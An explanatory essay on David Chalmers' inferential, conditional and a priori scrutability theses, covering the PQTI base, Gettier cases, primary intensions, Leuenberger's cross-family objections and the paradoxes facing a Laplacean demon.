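# Inferential, conditional and a priori scrutability: Chalmers' theses, the PQTI base and the Cosmoscope

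## What a scrutability thesis says

A scrutability thesis is the claim that ideal reasoning could reach all truths from a restricted class of basic truths, called the base. A truth that could be reached this way is scrutable from the base. The philosopher David Chalmers defends several such theses in *Constructing the World* (2012), which grew out of his 2010 John Locke lectures at Oxford. They differ in whether the reasoner believes the base truths or only supposes them, and in what else the reasoner may draw on.

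### Laplace's demon

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every item at one moment, and that could reason without limit. For such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Chalmers separates the intellect's information from its reasoning power. He calls the information the Laplacean truths, which are the laws of physics and the locations of all fundamental entities at a time, and he calls a being with that reasoning power a "Laplacean intellect". Laplacean scrutability is the thesis that, for every true proposition p, a Laplacean intellect who knew the Laplacean truths would be in a position to know p. The thesis implies, for example, that this intellect could work out tonight who will win tomorrow's election.

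Being in a position to know something is weaker than knowing it. Someone who has counted the chairs in two rooms is in a position to know the total, even if she never adds the numbers or adds them wrongly. Chalmers' lecture slides, *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, use the sum 68 + 57. A speaker may well get it wrong, but with enough reflection she would get it right without learning any new facts. An ideal reasoner always reaches such answers because she has no limits of time, memory or attention and makes no slips, but she has no extra information about the world. So evidence that real people misjudge a case does not refute a scrutability thesis, which makes such a thesis hard to test.

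Laplace's own version is almost certainly false. If quantum mechanics is not deterministic, the laws and the present state of the world may leave all three election results open. Many philosophers have argued that a demon who had never experienced colour would not know what it is like to see red. A demon with a complete objective map of history might still not know that today is Tuesday. Chalmers' remedy is to give the demon more information: the distribution of fundamental entities across all of space and time, truths about consciousness, the demon's own place and date, and moral or mathematical principles if it turns out to need them. He admits that this makes the demon's task less impressive, since a demon that already knows where every particle will be next week predicts little when it names the winner. The interesting claim that remains is that someone who knew only about the particles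 and the experiences could work out the election result from them.

A demon who knows the base truths has to live in the world they describe. Our world presumably contains no such demons, and extra information could not let a demon know that. Chalmers therefore lets the demon suppose the base truths instead of knowing them, and asks whether it could know that *if* they hold, *then* p. Finally, he requires the demon to see the connection without relying on perception, introspection or testimony. This gives three theses: inferential scrutability (the reasoner knows the base), conditional scrutability (she supposes it) and a priori scrutability (she supposes it and her justification does not depend on experience).

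### "A priori" and "compact"

A sentence is a priori if someone can know it with justification that does not depend on experience. The usual example is "All bachelors are unmarried". People need experience to learn the words, but they don't need to survey bachelors to know that the sentence is true. Tom Donaldson's (2014) review of *Constructing the World* explains that "can" here means something like "can, setting aside all contingent cognitive shortcomings", so a sentence may be a priori for a person even though its proof is infinitely long and she would die before finishing it. A sentence can also be a priori without being knowable with certainty. Chalmers reserves the term "conclusively a priori" for what someone can know with certainty and without relying on experience.

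Chalmers usually applies the term to sentences, and whether a sentence is a priori can vary with the speaker. Chalmers and the philosopher Frank Jackson give an example in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001). If the astronomer Leverrier uses "Neptune" as a name for whatever planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus, he can know a priori that Neptune, if it exists, disturbs the orbit of Uranus. His wife, who knows only that Neptune is something her husband is looking for, cannot know this a priori.

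The base also has to be compact. If it could contain every truth, every truth would follow from it and the thesis would be trivial. Chalmers asks that the base use expressions from only a small number of families, where the expressions in a family share a subject matter, such as fundamental physics or conscious experience. He leaves "small" vague, but suggests that fewer than ten families would be ideal, twenty acceptable, and more than a hundred "would be pushing things". The requirement is meant to exclude ordinary names and words such as "water", "kangaroo" and "table", since truths about kangaroos are among those the reasoner is supposed to work out.

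A limited vocabulary still allows tricks. One could code every truth of English into a single number, and the sentence stating that number would then settle all those truths. Chalmers bans such "trivializing mechanisms" without defining them. The missing definition matters less because the bases he later defends are specific, and anyone can check them for tricks.

### Carnap's definitions

The title *Constructing the World* is a homage to Rudolf Carnap's *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928). Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, tried to define every concept from a few basic ones. Apart from logic, he began with one relation, which holds between two of a subject's total experiences when they are similar in some respect. He used chains and circles of similarity to define sensory qualities, such as a shade of red, and used those qualities to define space and time. He then moved on to bodies,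 behaviour, other people's minds and finally culture.

Definitions would give scrutability almost for free. If "bachelor" means "unmarried man", then "John is a bachelor" follows by logic from "John is an unmarried man" together with the definition. Repeat this for every definable word and every truth comes out as a logical consequence of truths in the basic vocabulary plus definitions. Chalmers calls this definitional scrutability. Carnap thought that a single "world-sentence" could do the whole job. For a toy world containing just two dissimilar experiences, with R for similarity, it would run:

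∃x ∃y (x ≠ y & Rxx & Ryy & ¬Rxy & ¬Ryx & ∀w (w = x ∨ w = y))

In words: there are two things, each is similar to itself and not to the other, and there is nothing else.

Late in the book Carnap tried to do without R as well and to say only that *some* relation holds in this pattern. Carnap and the mathematician Max Newman both noticed a problem with this. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, then any two objects satisfy the new sentence, so it implies only how many things there are. Other critics attacked the construction from experience. Chalmers thinks a richer base answers all these objections, and he seems to be right, since the general project doesn't require a base as sparse as Carnap's.

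Enriching the base does not make the definitions adequate. A good definition has to do more than pick out the right things. If the bachelors happened to be exactly the untidy men, "untidy man" would pick them out without giving the meaning of "bachelor". (The *Aufbau* officially required only that a definition pick out the right things, which Carnap later called the book's greatest mistake.) When definitions are required to hold a priori, philosophers find counterexamples to nearly all of them. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no single condition is common to all games. Friedrich Waismann argued that no definition of an empirical term covers every possible case. Even "unmarried man" is questionable as a definition of "bachelor", because it includes men in long-term domestic partnerships. Chalmers grants that there may be adequate definitions nobody has found, but he does not want the thesis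 to depend on them.

### The Gettier case

Chalmers draws his alternative to definitions from a well-known case in which a definition failed. Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. In one, Smith believes, with good justification, that his acquaintance Jones owns a Ford. He validly infers from this that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, and he has no other basis for believing it. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

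Call this description G, and let K be the sentence "Smith knows that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona". Smith's belief is true, because Brown is in Barcelona, and justified, because he validly inferred it from something he was justified in believing. But nearly everyone who reads G judges that K is false, because Smith is right by luck.

G is enough for the reader to reach the verdict, even though it contains neither the word "know" nor any near-synonym. She needs no further facts, such as what is in Jones's garage or whether Smith exists. Chalmers and Jackson, who first used the case this way, conclude that the material conditional "if G, then not K" is a priori. The conditional is false only if G is true and "not K" is false, and a reader who grasps the concept of knowledge can rule out that combination by reflection.

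Nobody has a satisfactory definition of knowledge. After Gettier, philosophers tried "justified true belief not essentially grounded in a falsehood". A counterexample is a man who looks at the one real barn in a district full of fakes. His belief that he is seeing a barn is true, justified and not grounded in any falsehood, yet he does not seem to know it. Eventually there were definitions with fourteen clauses, and there were counterexamples to those too. Philosophers rejected these definitions by judging whether people in particular cases had knowledge, so those judgments cannot have depended on a definition. An a priori link between two descriptions therefore does not require that anyone can define the words of one in the words of the other.

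A critic might reply that the reader relies on a short rule after all, for instance that a belief inferred solely from a false belief is not knowledge. Chalmers allows that some such rule may hold for the *absence* of knowledge. He doubts that there is a manageable list of rules for its presence, since such a list would amount to the missing definition, and he adds that philosophers accept or reject the proposed rules by trying them on cases. Perhaps people tacitly grasp a definition that they cannot state. Even so, one can have reason to accept the verdict without first having the definition. (Jackson is somewhat more hopeful than Chalmers that finite definitions will turn up.)

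As Timothy Williamson and others have pointed out, the usual short descriptions of a Gettier case leave room for odd ways of filling in the details, such as one in which Smith has further evidence. The stipulation that Smith has no other basis for his belief solves this problem for the verdict on knowledge. It doesn't solve it for the verdict that his belief is justified, because something that G does not mention might undermine his justification. Chalmers answers that a full enough specification of the case would settle the matter. That seems right, but only an idealized reader could take in a specification of that length.

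The case also proves less than a scrutability thesis needs. G uses the concepts of belief, justification and valid inference, which are closely related to knowledge. The case therefore gives good reason to think that definitions are unnecessary, but no reason yet to think that a description in terms of particles and experiences would be enough. Chalmers and Jackson first argue that for most concepts there is *some* sufficient description that avoids the concept, and only then ask whether a description built on physics and experience is sufficient. They allow that perhaps no description that avoids the concept of time could settle truths about time, and that the same may hold for space, cause and consciousness. Concepts like these are natural candidates for the vocabulary of the base.

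### Primary intensions

Chalmers proposes that a pattern of verdicts, rather than a definition, captures what a speaker grasps in understanding a word. Each verdict is a judgment about what the word applies to, supposing that a particular scenario is actual. A scenario is a complete way the world might be, for all that anyone can know a priori. The primary intension of a term is the function that takes each scenario to the things the term picks out there, and the primary intension of a sentence takes each scenario to true or false. According to Chalmers' *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, a sentence's primary intension is true at a scenario if the sentence is scrutable from a canonical description of that scenario.

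"Water" is the stock example. Suppose that the clear drinkable liquid in the rivers and oceans turns out to consist of H2O. Then water is H2O. Suppose instead that it turns out to consist of some other compound, XYZ. Then water is XYZ. Anyone who has the concept can see both conditionals without doing any chemistry, and chemistry is needed only to learn which supposition is correct. (It is a separate question what "water" would have picked out if XYZ had filled the oceans of a world that in fact has H2O. A secondary intension records the answers to questions of that sort.)

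Names work the same way. Saul Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and that his friend Gödel stole the proof. If that is what happened, "Gödel" still refers to the thief, so the name cannot mean "the man who proved incompleteness". The case refutes that definition but doesn't count against the name's intension, which picks out the thief in this scenario, as Kripke does. Longer descriptions may approximate the intension more closely without ever matching it exactly.

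Intensions have this immunity to counterexamples because they include the correct verdict on each one, which assumes that there is a correct verdict. Chalmers and Jackson concede that some concepts may no longer have a determinate application in scenarios very far from what people take for granted. The verdict must also be the one a speaker *should* give. Donaldson's example is a correct addition of two five-digit numbers, which is true in every scenario even though many speakers would not always call it true when asked.

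Donaldson's other example shows why intensions need a scrutability thesis. Woodchucks and groundhogs are the same animals, but a speaker with misleading evidence may reasonably think they are two species. If she is told that a field contains three woodchucks, she will apply "woodchuck" to all three, but if she is told that the same field contains three groundhogs, she will apply the word to none of them. To get one answer per scenario, Chalmers needs a standard vocabulary that can describe every scenario completely without words like these. He therefore needs a base that works for all scenarios, not only the actual one.

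### Where the idea came from and what it is for

Chalmers explored an early version of the thesis in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), in a chapter arguing that almost everything apart from consciousness logically supervenes on the physical, which means roughly that the physical facts settle the rest as a matter of logic and concepts. Chalmers and Jackson developed it in 2001 in reply to Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, who had denied that truths about water or life follow a priori from microphysics. The dispute was about reductive explanation, which explains one kind of phenomenon wholly in terms of a more basic kind. Chalmers and Jackson hold that such an explanation requires the other truths to follow a priori from the basic ones, so if truths about consciousness do not follow a priori from physics, physics does not reductively explain consciousness. By 2012 Chalmers also wanted the thesis for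 a theory of meaning. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, but people had to discover this, and the two names have different primary intensions because in some scenarios the evening star and the morning star are different bodies. Applied to thoughts, primary intensions are meant to provide a kind of content that depends only on the thinker's internal state. Chalmers stresses that these uses call for different versions of the thesis, and that some could fail while others succeed. The stronger versions are more contested. Schroeter (2014), in *Scrutability and Epistemic Updating*, objects that they depend on controversial norms for answering "what is x?" questions, and that semantic externalists, who think a word's meaning depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, have good reason to reject those norms.

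## The PQTI base: physics, experience, indexicals and a closing clause

The base that Chalmers defends at greatest length is PQTI, which consists of physical truths (P), truths about conscious experience (Q, for "qualia"), a "that's-all" truth (T) and indexical truths (I). He chooses this mixture because simpler bases look too small. *Scrutability and the Aufbau* (2012), the first chapter of *Constructing the World*, considers three of them. A purely logical base faces the problem that Carnap and Newman noticed. Truths about experience probably do not settle all the truths of physics, and reasoning from microphysical truths alone apparently cannot settle what it is like to see red.

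### What goes into each part

P contains microphysical truths, which Chalmers defines as fundamental physical truths in the language of a completed physics, about whatever particles, waves or fields that physics recognises. P also contains macrophysical truths, which describe things of any size in the language of classical physics. That language can describe the mass, shape and velocity of a body on a stove, but it has no word for "kettle". Finally, P includes laws and counterfactuals that connect these truths, for instance that the body would have accelerated at a certain rate if a certain force had acted on it.

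Q specifies exactly what it is like to be each conscious subject at every time. Chalmers and Jackson require Q to describe experiences in terms of what they are like. The description "the kind of experience that ripe tomatoes usually cause" does not qualify, because a person could understand it without knowing what the experience is like. Q also includes the laws that connect experiences with one another and with physical states, and the 2012 version includes the corresponding counterfactuals as well.

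I consists of truths of the form "I am D1" and "now is D2", where D1 fits exactly one subject and D2 fits exactly one time. Without I, a reasoner could not work out that it is now March. Since "I" and "now" refer to different people and times on different occasions, each subject strictly speaking has a separate PQTI at each moment. T is the statement that nothing exists beyond what the rest of the base requires, and without it a reasoner could not rule out ghosts.

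### Mary and the case for Q

In 1982, Jackson published the best-known argument that physics leaves out experience. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical truth about colour vision, including everything that happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees one. She seems to learn what it is like to see red, and thereby to learn something about other people as well. But she already knew every physical truth about them. So there are truths about them that she could not work out from the physical truths, however well she reasoned.

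Some philosophers reply that Mary gains only an ability, such as imagining red, and learns no new truth. Others say she lacked a concept, not information. A variant of the case makes the second reply less convincing. Suppose someone shows Mary an unlabelled red patch before she leaves the room. She now has a concept of that experience, but she still seems unable to work out from physics whether other people have that experience when they look at tomatoes.

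Besides leaving out truths about experience, a base without Q could fail to settle ordinary truths about objects, such as whether a tomato is red or a stove is hot. Chalmers and Jackson note that to know whether an object is red, one arguably has to know whether it is the sort of object that causes a certain colour experience. The same may be true of heat.

Listing Q separately from P may look like a concession to dualism, the view that experience is something over and above the physical. It isn't one, because a base can contain redundant truths. Suppose that PQTI implies some ordinary truth M. Either PTI already implies M, and Q was not needed, or it does not, and the gap is one that Q closes. A physicalist who thinks that an ideal Mary could have worked out what red is like will take the first option for every M, and a dualist can take the second where experience matters. Many physicalists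 hold an intermediate view. They accept that Mary could not have worked it out, but they explain this by the special concepts people use to think about experience, and they hold that the experience itself is physical. They can accept PQTI too. (T does need an adjustment. If experience goes beyond physics, it is false that the world contains nothing beyond what P requires, so T has to be about P and Q together.)

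Polger, in *Review of David J. Chalmers’ Constructing the World*, observes that for Chalmers the question of physicalism is whether Q is scrutable in a special way from PTI. If it is not, there is a gap in what a reasoner can work out. Getting from this gap to dualism requires the further premise that physicalism about experience is false if there is such a gap. Chalmers and Jackson accept that premise, while Block and Stalnaker reject it, but one can use PQTI as a base without taking a side.

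### The leaner base of 2001

In their 2001 paper, Chalmers and Jackson used the same four letters, but P contained only microphysical truths and fundamental laws. To get from this P to truths about rivers, a reasoner must first work out where the medium-sized bodies are. Quantum mechanics makes this step contentious, because its interpreters disagree about how its mathematics relates to definite positions. Chalmers and Jackson set the problem aside by taking it for granted that P includes or implies the position, velocity and mass of microscopic entities. For simplicity, they suggested assuming something like David Bohm's interpretation, on which particles always have definite positions. They thought their claim could also be defended on other interpretations, with more complications.

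The 2012 base makes this assumption much less important, because P now includes the positions and masses of large bodies directly. The added counterfactuals also help with words such as "fragile" and "soluble", which concern what would happen to a thing under certain conditions.

This broader base is less useful in the dispute with Block and Stalnaker, which was about *microphysics*. A derivation that starts from macrophysical truths does not answer them until someone shows that those truths follow from microphysical ones. The contents list of *Constructing the World* shows that Chalmers treats macrophysical and counterfactual truths separately, in the chapter on hard cases. So the 2012 thesis is easier to defend, but taken alone it supports less about reductive explanation. The extra truths matter less for a theory of meaning, which mainly needs a base free of words like "water" and "kettle".

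### What could be added

On a rough count, PQTI uses eight families of expressions: fundamental physics, classical physics, experience, laws and counterfactuals, "I" and "now", the "that's-all" clause, logic, and mathematics. This is few enough to be ideal by Chalmers' standard. The number of words in a family doesn't matter, so even if describing all possible experiences took infinitely many words, those words would make up one family. Proper names do not form a family, since all they have in common is their grammar.

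A base can also use a vocabulary without including every truth in that vocabulary. P uses numbers but need not include the truths of pure mathematics. This raises a question about very hard mathematical claims, such as the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Chalmers lists deep mathematical truths among the hard cases for PQTI, along with vague, moral and some metaphysical truths. He suggests three ways of handling such cases. The sentence in question may have no determinate truth-value, or a more powerful reasoner might be able to settle it a priori. If neither is right, one can add the missing truths to the base. Adding all of mathematics would bring in no new family, while adding colour words or "ought" would bring in one each. The enlarged base would be a less plausible inventory of what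 is fundamental, but it would remain compact.

Chalmers counts "believes" as another addition that would leave the base small, and the word itself adds only one family. But the sentence "Sue believes that kangaroos hop" also contains the word "kangaroos", so the base would have to describe what people believe without using the ordinary vocabulary it is supposed to exclude. Adding "knows" would be worse, because if Sue knows that kangaroos hop, then kangaroos hop. A base that included everything known by some omniscient being would therefore immediately imply every truth.

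Such a base would contain a trivializing mechanism. Chalmers gives the example of a base that uses only expressions for propositions and the words "is true". Every sentence would follow trivially from the truth that the corresponding proposition is true. As with the number that codes all the truths of English, a single family would encode truths from every other family. Colour words are harmless, since a full list of the colours of things would not reveal who won an election. The numbers in P are harmless too. A particle's exact position might happen to match the code for all the truths of English, but a reasoner would have no a priori grounds for reading it as a code.

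The general thesis is hard to refute because its defenders can enlarge the base. Polger reports that Chalmers considers it obvious that all truths are scrutable in some sense from some base, since one can always add truths to the base or allow more kinds of inference. A critic who finds a truth that is not scrutable from PQTI has refuted the claim about PQTI, but to refute the claim that there is *some* compact base, she would have to show that there are too many independent families of truths for any compact base to include.

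### What could be taken away

Chalmers also thinks that PQTI may be larger than necessary, and he sketches a way to shrink it in his lecture slides. For example, one can replace a statement about charge with the statement that *some* property plays such-and-such a role in making things attract and repel one another. The result, called a Ramsey sentence after Frank Ramsey, avoids the theoretical word "charge" but still uses words for causes and for what people can observe. Truths about observable qualities may in turn follow from truths about experience, causation, space and time, for instance if red things are those that normally cause a certain experience. Perhaps even truths about space and time follow from truths about experience and causation. That would leave a base of experience, causation and indexicals, plus logic and a few other general notions.

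Keeping causation in the base protects this proposal from Newman's problem, because it is not trivial that a relation which makes things attract one another holds in a given pattern.

The step about space is the least secure, and Chalmers marks it with a question mark. If "space" means roughly whatever normally produces spatial experience, a description of the world in spatial terms is already partly about experience, which is awkward for someone who wants to contrast the two. Daniel Stoljar has argued that the dualist and structuralist parts of Chalmers' philosophy conflict. Chalmers replies in *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies* that structuralism and dualism, as usually understood, are not even prima facie in tension. His title refers to a narrower conflict between defining space by its role and holding that we can conceive of zombies, which are physically just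 like people but have no experience. The arguments that ordinary truths are scrutable from PQTI do not depend on any of these reductions.

### Truths that mix vocabularies

Chalmers extends the thesis to hard cases, and then shrinks the base, by taking one family of expressions at a time. Leuenberger (2019), in *Structural problems for reductionism*, argues that this procedure misses sentences that combine families. Some combinations are harmless. If the base implies that something is square and also implies that something is red, it implies the conjunction. But it may not imply that something is *both* square and red:

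∃x (Fx & Gx)

In a world with two things, exactly one of which is F and exactly one of which is G, the same thing may be both, or one may be F and the other G. The truths that use only F and logic are the same in both cases, and so are the truths that use only G and logic. Together, these truths do not settle whether anything is both F and G.

Leuenberger's example about physics and experience has two worlds of five things each. Two physically similar observers look at two objects of different physical types, and a fifth object, which nobody sees, is of the same type as the first observer's object. In one world the first observer has a green experience and the second a red one. In the other world the experiences are swapped. The purely physical truths are the same in both worlds, and so are the purely phenomenal truths, since each world has one observer with a green experience and one with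 a red experience. But the unseen object presumably has the colour of the object it physically resembles, so "There are two green things" is true in the first world and false in the second.

This doesn't refute the claim that PQTI is a base, and Leuenberger says he isn't trying to refute it. Q includes laws that link physical states to experiences, and those laws differ between his two worlds. His example does raise a difficulty for arguments that proceed in stages. For instance, someone might argue that colours follow from physics and experience together, that experience follows from physics, and that colours therefore follow from physics alone. If "physics and experience together" means two separate lists, the argument is valid, but the example casts doubt on its first premise. If the phrase also covers sentences that mix the two vocabularies, the first premise is plausible, but the argument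 is invalid, because showing that the purely phenomenal truths follow from physics does not show that the mixed ones do.

Leuenberger also has an example that bears on PQTI more directly. Ann touches a hot stove, her C-fibres (the nerve fibres that philosophers usually pair with pain) fire, she is in pain, and her hand jerks back. Suppose the base settles every counterfactual about any two of these three events. Would her hand have jerked back if she had been in pain *without* the firing, or if there had been firing *without* pain? The answers depend on how pain, firing and movement are related:

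| View of pain and its cause | Jerk, given pain without firing? | Jerk, given firing without pain? |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism, with pain and firing each sufficient to cause the movement | Yes | Yes |
| Dualism, with pain as the real cause | Yes | No |
| Dualism, with firing as the real cause | No | Yes |
| One kind of physicalism | No | No |

If all four views are compatible with the base, the base does not settle these counterfactuals. Leuenberger points out that the counterfactuals Chalmers allows into PQTI do not include any whose if-clause mixes vocabularies in this way. A defender could add them, which would make the base somewhat less elegant, or could deny that an ideal reasoner would find all four views compatible with everything else in the base.

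There are also more general repairs. Chalmers already allows that odd sentences such as "the number two is a set of sets" may have no determinate truth-value, and he could say the same about troublesome mixed sentences. Leuenberger answers that philosophy is full of mixed sentences, such as "some minds are brains" and "all sentient organisms have rights", and that the thesis loses much of its interest if many of them are indeterminate. Another option is to return to Carnap's definitions, which one could substitute into any sentence, mixed or not. But Chalmers wanted to avoid relying on definitions, and Leuenberger warns that suitable ones may not exist even in a language with infinitely long sentences. Leuenberger also tries replacing a priori implication with metaphysical grounding, the relation between a truth and whatever makes it true, but finds the same structural problem.

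In the talk abstract *Scrutability and the Problem of Cross-Family Quantification*, Leuenberger mentions another possible repair, which is to assume that the fundamental structure of the world lacks certain symmetries. If no two things occupy exactly the same position in that structure, each thing has a description in base terms that fits it alone, and these descriptions can serve as names. A reasoner can then ask of each thing, under its description, whether it is square and whether it is red, and the answers logically settle whether anything is both. She must still be able to attach "square" and "red" to the descriptions. Asymmetry does not help if she has only two separate lists, since in the example with F and G the property F already distinguishes the two things. The assumption may well be true of the actual world, but not of every scenario. A universe containing only two indistinguishable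 spheres seems conceivable, so this repair is not available for the version of the thesis that has to cover all scenarios.

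## Inferential, conditional and a priori scrutability

The versions of the scrutability thesis differ in what a reasoner may do with a base such as PQTI, which is a class of truths. Chalmers defines each version through a relation between a sentence S, a class of sentences C and a subject s. C′ is a conjunction of sentences from C, possibly infinitely long.

- S is inferentially scrutable from C for s if learning C would put s in a position to know S.
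- S is conditionally scrutable from C for s if s is in a position to know, without first learning C, that if C′ holds then S does.
- S is a priori scrutable from C for s if s can know the material conditional C′ ⊃ S with justification that does not depend on experience.

The thesis for each relation is that all truths stand in that relation, for every subject, to the true members of a single compact class. The class is the same for everybody, but its true members differ, since "I am D1" is true for only one person. In Chalmers' online glossary, the entry for the thesis A Priori Scrutability has "conditionally scrutable", apparently a slip for "a priori scrutable", since it makes the entry identical to the one for Conditional Scrutability. Chalmers' *Introduction* (2012) to *Constructing the World* has the intended version, on which the reasoner must know the conditional a priori.

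### Water is H2O

Suppose Ana lives in 1700 and knows no chemistry. If she learned PQTI, she would know where every molecule is, which body is hers and what experiences she has had. She could work out that she has drunk a certain clear liquid all her life, that she and her neighbours make the sound "water" when they want some, and that the liquid consists almost entirely of H2O molecules. She would then be in a position to know that water is H2O, so this truth is inferentially scrutable from PQTI for her.

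In the conditional version, Ana only supposes that PQTI holds and asks whether, on that supposition, water is H2O. She may use anything she already knows, such as that there is water in her well. On the supposition, the liquid in her well is H2O, so she can know that *if* PQTI holds, water is H2O, without knowing whether PQTI holds.

Under the a priori version, Ana may not rely on what she remembers about the well. Let C be a much smaller base than PQTI, containing only the sentence "The liquid in Ana's well is H2O". "Water is H2O" is conditionally scrutable from C for Ana, because she knows that the liquid in her well is water, but it is not a priori scrutable from C, because she knows this only from experience. PQTI describes the well, Ana's visits to it and her experiences of drinking, so if she supposes that PQTI is true, she may be able to work out whatever she would otherwise have remembered.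 Chalmers argues that she always can. This argument, known as frontloading, is his main route from the conditional version to the a priori one.

Chalmers also puts the conditional version in terms of credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1:

cr\*(S | C′) = 1

cr(S | C′) stands for a person's credence in S on the supposition that C′. Ana, who has never heard of hydrogen, may have a credence close to zero that water is H2O, but on the supposition of PQTI her credence should be 1. The asterisk marks an "insulated" credence, which leaves out a reasoner's doubts about her own reliability. It leaves them out because, as *Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt* (2012) explains, someone who supposes that he is unreliable about mathematics should suspend judgment even about mathematical truths. If people can know things of which they are slightly less than certain, the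 credence formulation is stricter than the knowledge formulation.

### Why a material conditional is too weak

A material conditional A ⊃ B is true whenever A is false, so anyone who thinks A unlikely should think A ⊃ B likely, whatever B is. Let A be "It will snow tomorrow" and B be "The trains will run on time". Suppose that Ben gives snow a credence of 0.01, and that he gives punctual trains a credence of 0.1 on the supposition of snow. Then:

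cr(A ⊃ B) = 1 − cr(A) × (1 − cr(B | A)) = 1 − 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.991

Ben should be almost certain of the material conditional. But if someone asks him whether the trains will run on time if it snows, he should say that they probably won't. The ordinary "if" here expresses an indicative conditional. *Tenable conditionals* sets out the Ramsey test, a common proposal about how confident to be in such a conditional. On this test, one supposes that the antecedent is actually true and sees what credence the consequent then gets. Ben's confidence that the trains will run on time if it snows should therefore be 0.1.

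PQTI is far less likely than snow. If Ana gives it a credence of 10⁻²⁴, which is far too high, then her credence in "PQTI ⊃ water is H2O" must be at least 1 − 10⁻²⁴, and the same is true of her credence in "PQTI ⊃ water is XYZ". High credence in a material conditional is therefore not evidence that the base supports the conclusion.

A modern chemist knows from background knowledge that the rivers do not contain XYZ, so she knows the material conditional "the rivers contain XYZ ⊃ water is H2O" simply because its antecedent is false. Yet if she supposes that the rivers turn out to contain XYZ and always have, she should conclude that water is XYZ. The definition of conditional scrutability therefore needs an indicative conditional or a conditional credence. *Scrying an Indeterminate World* (Turner 2014) uses an indicative conditional to define conditional scrutability and a material one to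 define a priori scrutability.

### Improbable antecedents and certainty

The a priori version's use of a material conditional needs explaining. PQTI is still very improbable for someone who sets her experience aside, so she too has good reason to be nearly certain of "PQTI ⊃ water is XYZ".

She can't take the chemist's shortcut, at least. The chemist knows that the antecedent is false, but nobody can know that PQTI is false, because PQTI is true. A reasoner without empirical evidence also cannot know that any other scenario does not obtain, because on Chalmers' definition a sentence is epistemically possible only if its negation is not a priori. In his second chapter Chalmers gives a nearly equivalent definition of a priori scrutability, on which S follows logically from sentences in C together with a priori truths. "PQTI is false" is not available as a premise on that definition either,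 because it is not true.

The remaining case is that PQTI is merely improbable. This makes the conditional highly probable, but a priori scrutability requires *knowledge* of the conditional, and high probability does not in general amount to knowledge. Someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets has excellent reason to believe that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. Chalmers also offers an alternative definition, on which a sentence is a priori if there is an a priori warrant for believing it. On this definition, the improbability of PQTI must not count as a warrant, because otherwise "PQTI ⊃ water is XYZ" would be a priori, as would every other material conditional with PQTI as its antecedent.

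Requiring certainty gives a cleaner solution. The formula for Ben's trains can be rearranged as follows:

1 − cr(C′ ⊃ S) = cr(C′) × (1 − cr(S | C′))

If a reasoner is certain of the material conditional, the left side is zero. So if she gives the base C′ nonzero credence, cr(S | C′) must be 1. If she is less than certain of the material conditional, what her credence in it implies about cr(S | C′) depends on how improbable the base is. If cr(C′) is 10⁻²⁴, her credence in the material conditional is 1 − 10⁻²⁶ when cr(S | C′) is 0.99, and still 1 − 10⁻²⁴ when cr(S | C′) is zero.

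According to the Qualitative Thesis, discussed by Boylan and Schultheis in *Attitudes, Conditionals and Margins for Error*, if a person is not sure that A is false, she is sure of the indicative conditional "if A, B" exactly when she is sure of the material conditional A ⊃ B. If the thesis is right, a scrutability claim about what a reasoner is certain of can use either conditional, provided that she has not ruled out the base.

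A base with a credence of exactly zero is still a problem, because the formula then implies nothing about cr(S | C′). Some bases must have zero credence if particles can be anywhere in a continuous space, since there are then too many complete descriptions for each to have a positive credence. The usual remedy is to treat conditional credence as basic instead of calculating it from unconditional credences. Chalmers' definitions allow this, since he explains conditional credence directly in terms of supposition.

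Chalmers has argued that Bayesianism, the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability and change in step with evidence, supports the existence of a priori truths, because on that view no evidence could make it rational to revise scrutability conditionals. *Are scrutability conditionals rationally deniable?* (2021) objects that even if nobody can rationally *change* her mind about such a conditional, she might rationally deny it from the start. The paper suggests that Chalmers could fill this gap with theorems on which rational people with different starting points come to agree as evidence accumulates. But showing that the theorems apply here in effect requires assuming scrutability. So the laws of probability alone seem not to make anyone certain that water is H2O given PQTI. If Ana is entitled to certainty, it is because of what she grasps in understanding "water".

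### The demon's paradoxes

Chalmers also prefers supposition to knowledge because no demon could know that our world contains no demons. One could instead require the demon to know the truths about its own world, which would be like ours with a demon added. But Chalmers describes three kinds of paradox in his *Introduction* that could then arise.

The paradox of complexity is that the demon's mind would have to be as complex as the whole universe, although it is only one part of it. Compactness doesn't help, because it limits the vocabulary of the base and not the number of truths in it. (The paradox has less force if the universe is infinite, since an infinite collection can be the same size as one of its parts. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers.)

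The paradox of prediction concerns the demon's own actions. Suppose the demon has decided to do the opposite of whatever it predicts it will do. If it works out from the base that it will raise its arm at noon, it will keep its arm down, and the base was false. The same problem arises if it predicts that it will keep its arm down. So no demon can both know the complete base and carry out this plan. A reasoner who considers possible histories as suppositions doesn't face this problem, because she doesn't learn from any of them which action to avoid.

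The paradox of knowability is the most damaging to the inferential version. It comes from a short proof that Frederick Fitch published in 1963. Fitch credited an anonymous referee, whom Joe Salerno later identified as the logician Alonzo Church. Let p be a truth that nobody ever knows. Perhaps the number of hairs on Napoleon's head when he died was even, and nobody ever counted them. Now consider the sentence

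Q: p, and nobody knows that p.

Q is true. If somebody knew Q, they would also know p, because anyone who knows a conjunction knows both halves. But people can know only what is true, so Q would be true, and nobody would know p. That is a contradiction, so nobody can know Q.

The proof was a serious problem for theories on which all truths are knowable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) gives Michael Dummett's semantic antirealism, on which any truth is verifiable, as an arguable example. The proof also refutes the claim that learning the base would put someone in a position to know *every* truth. If Ana learned enough of the base to work out p, she could come to know p, but she could not come to know Q, because her knowing p would make the second half of Q false.

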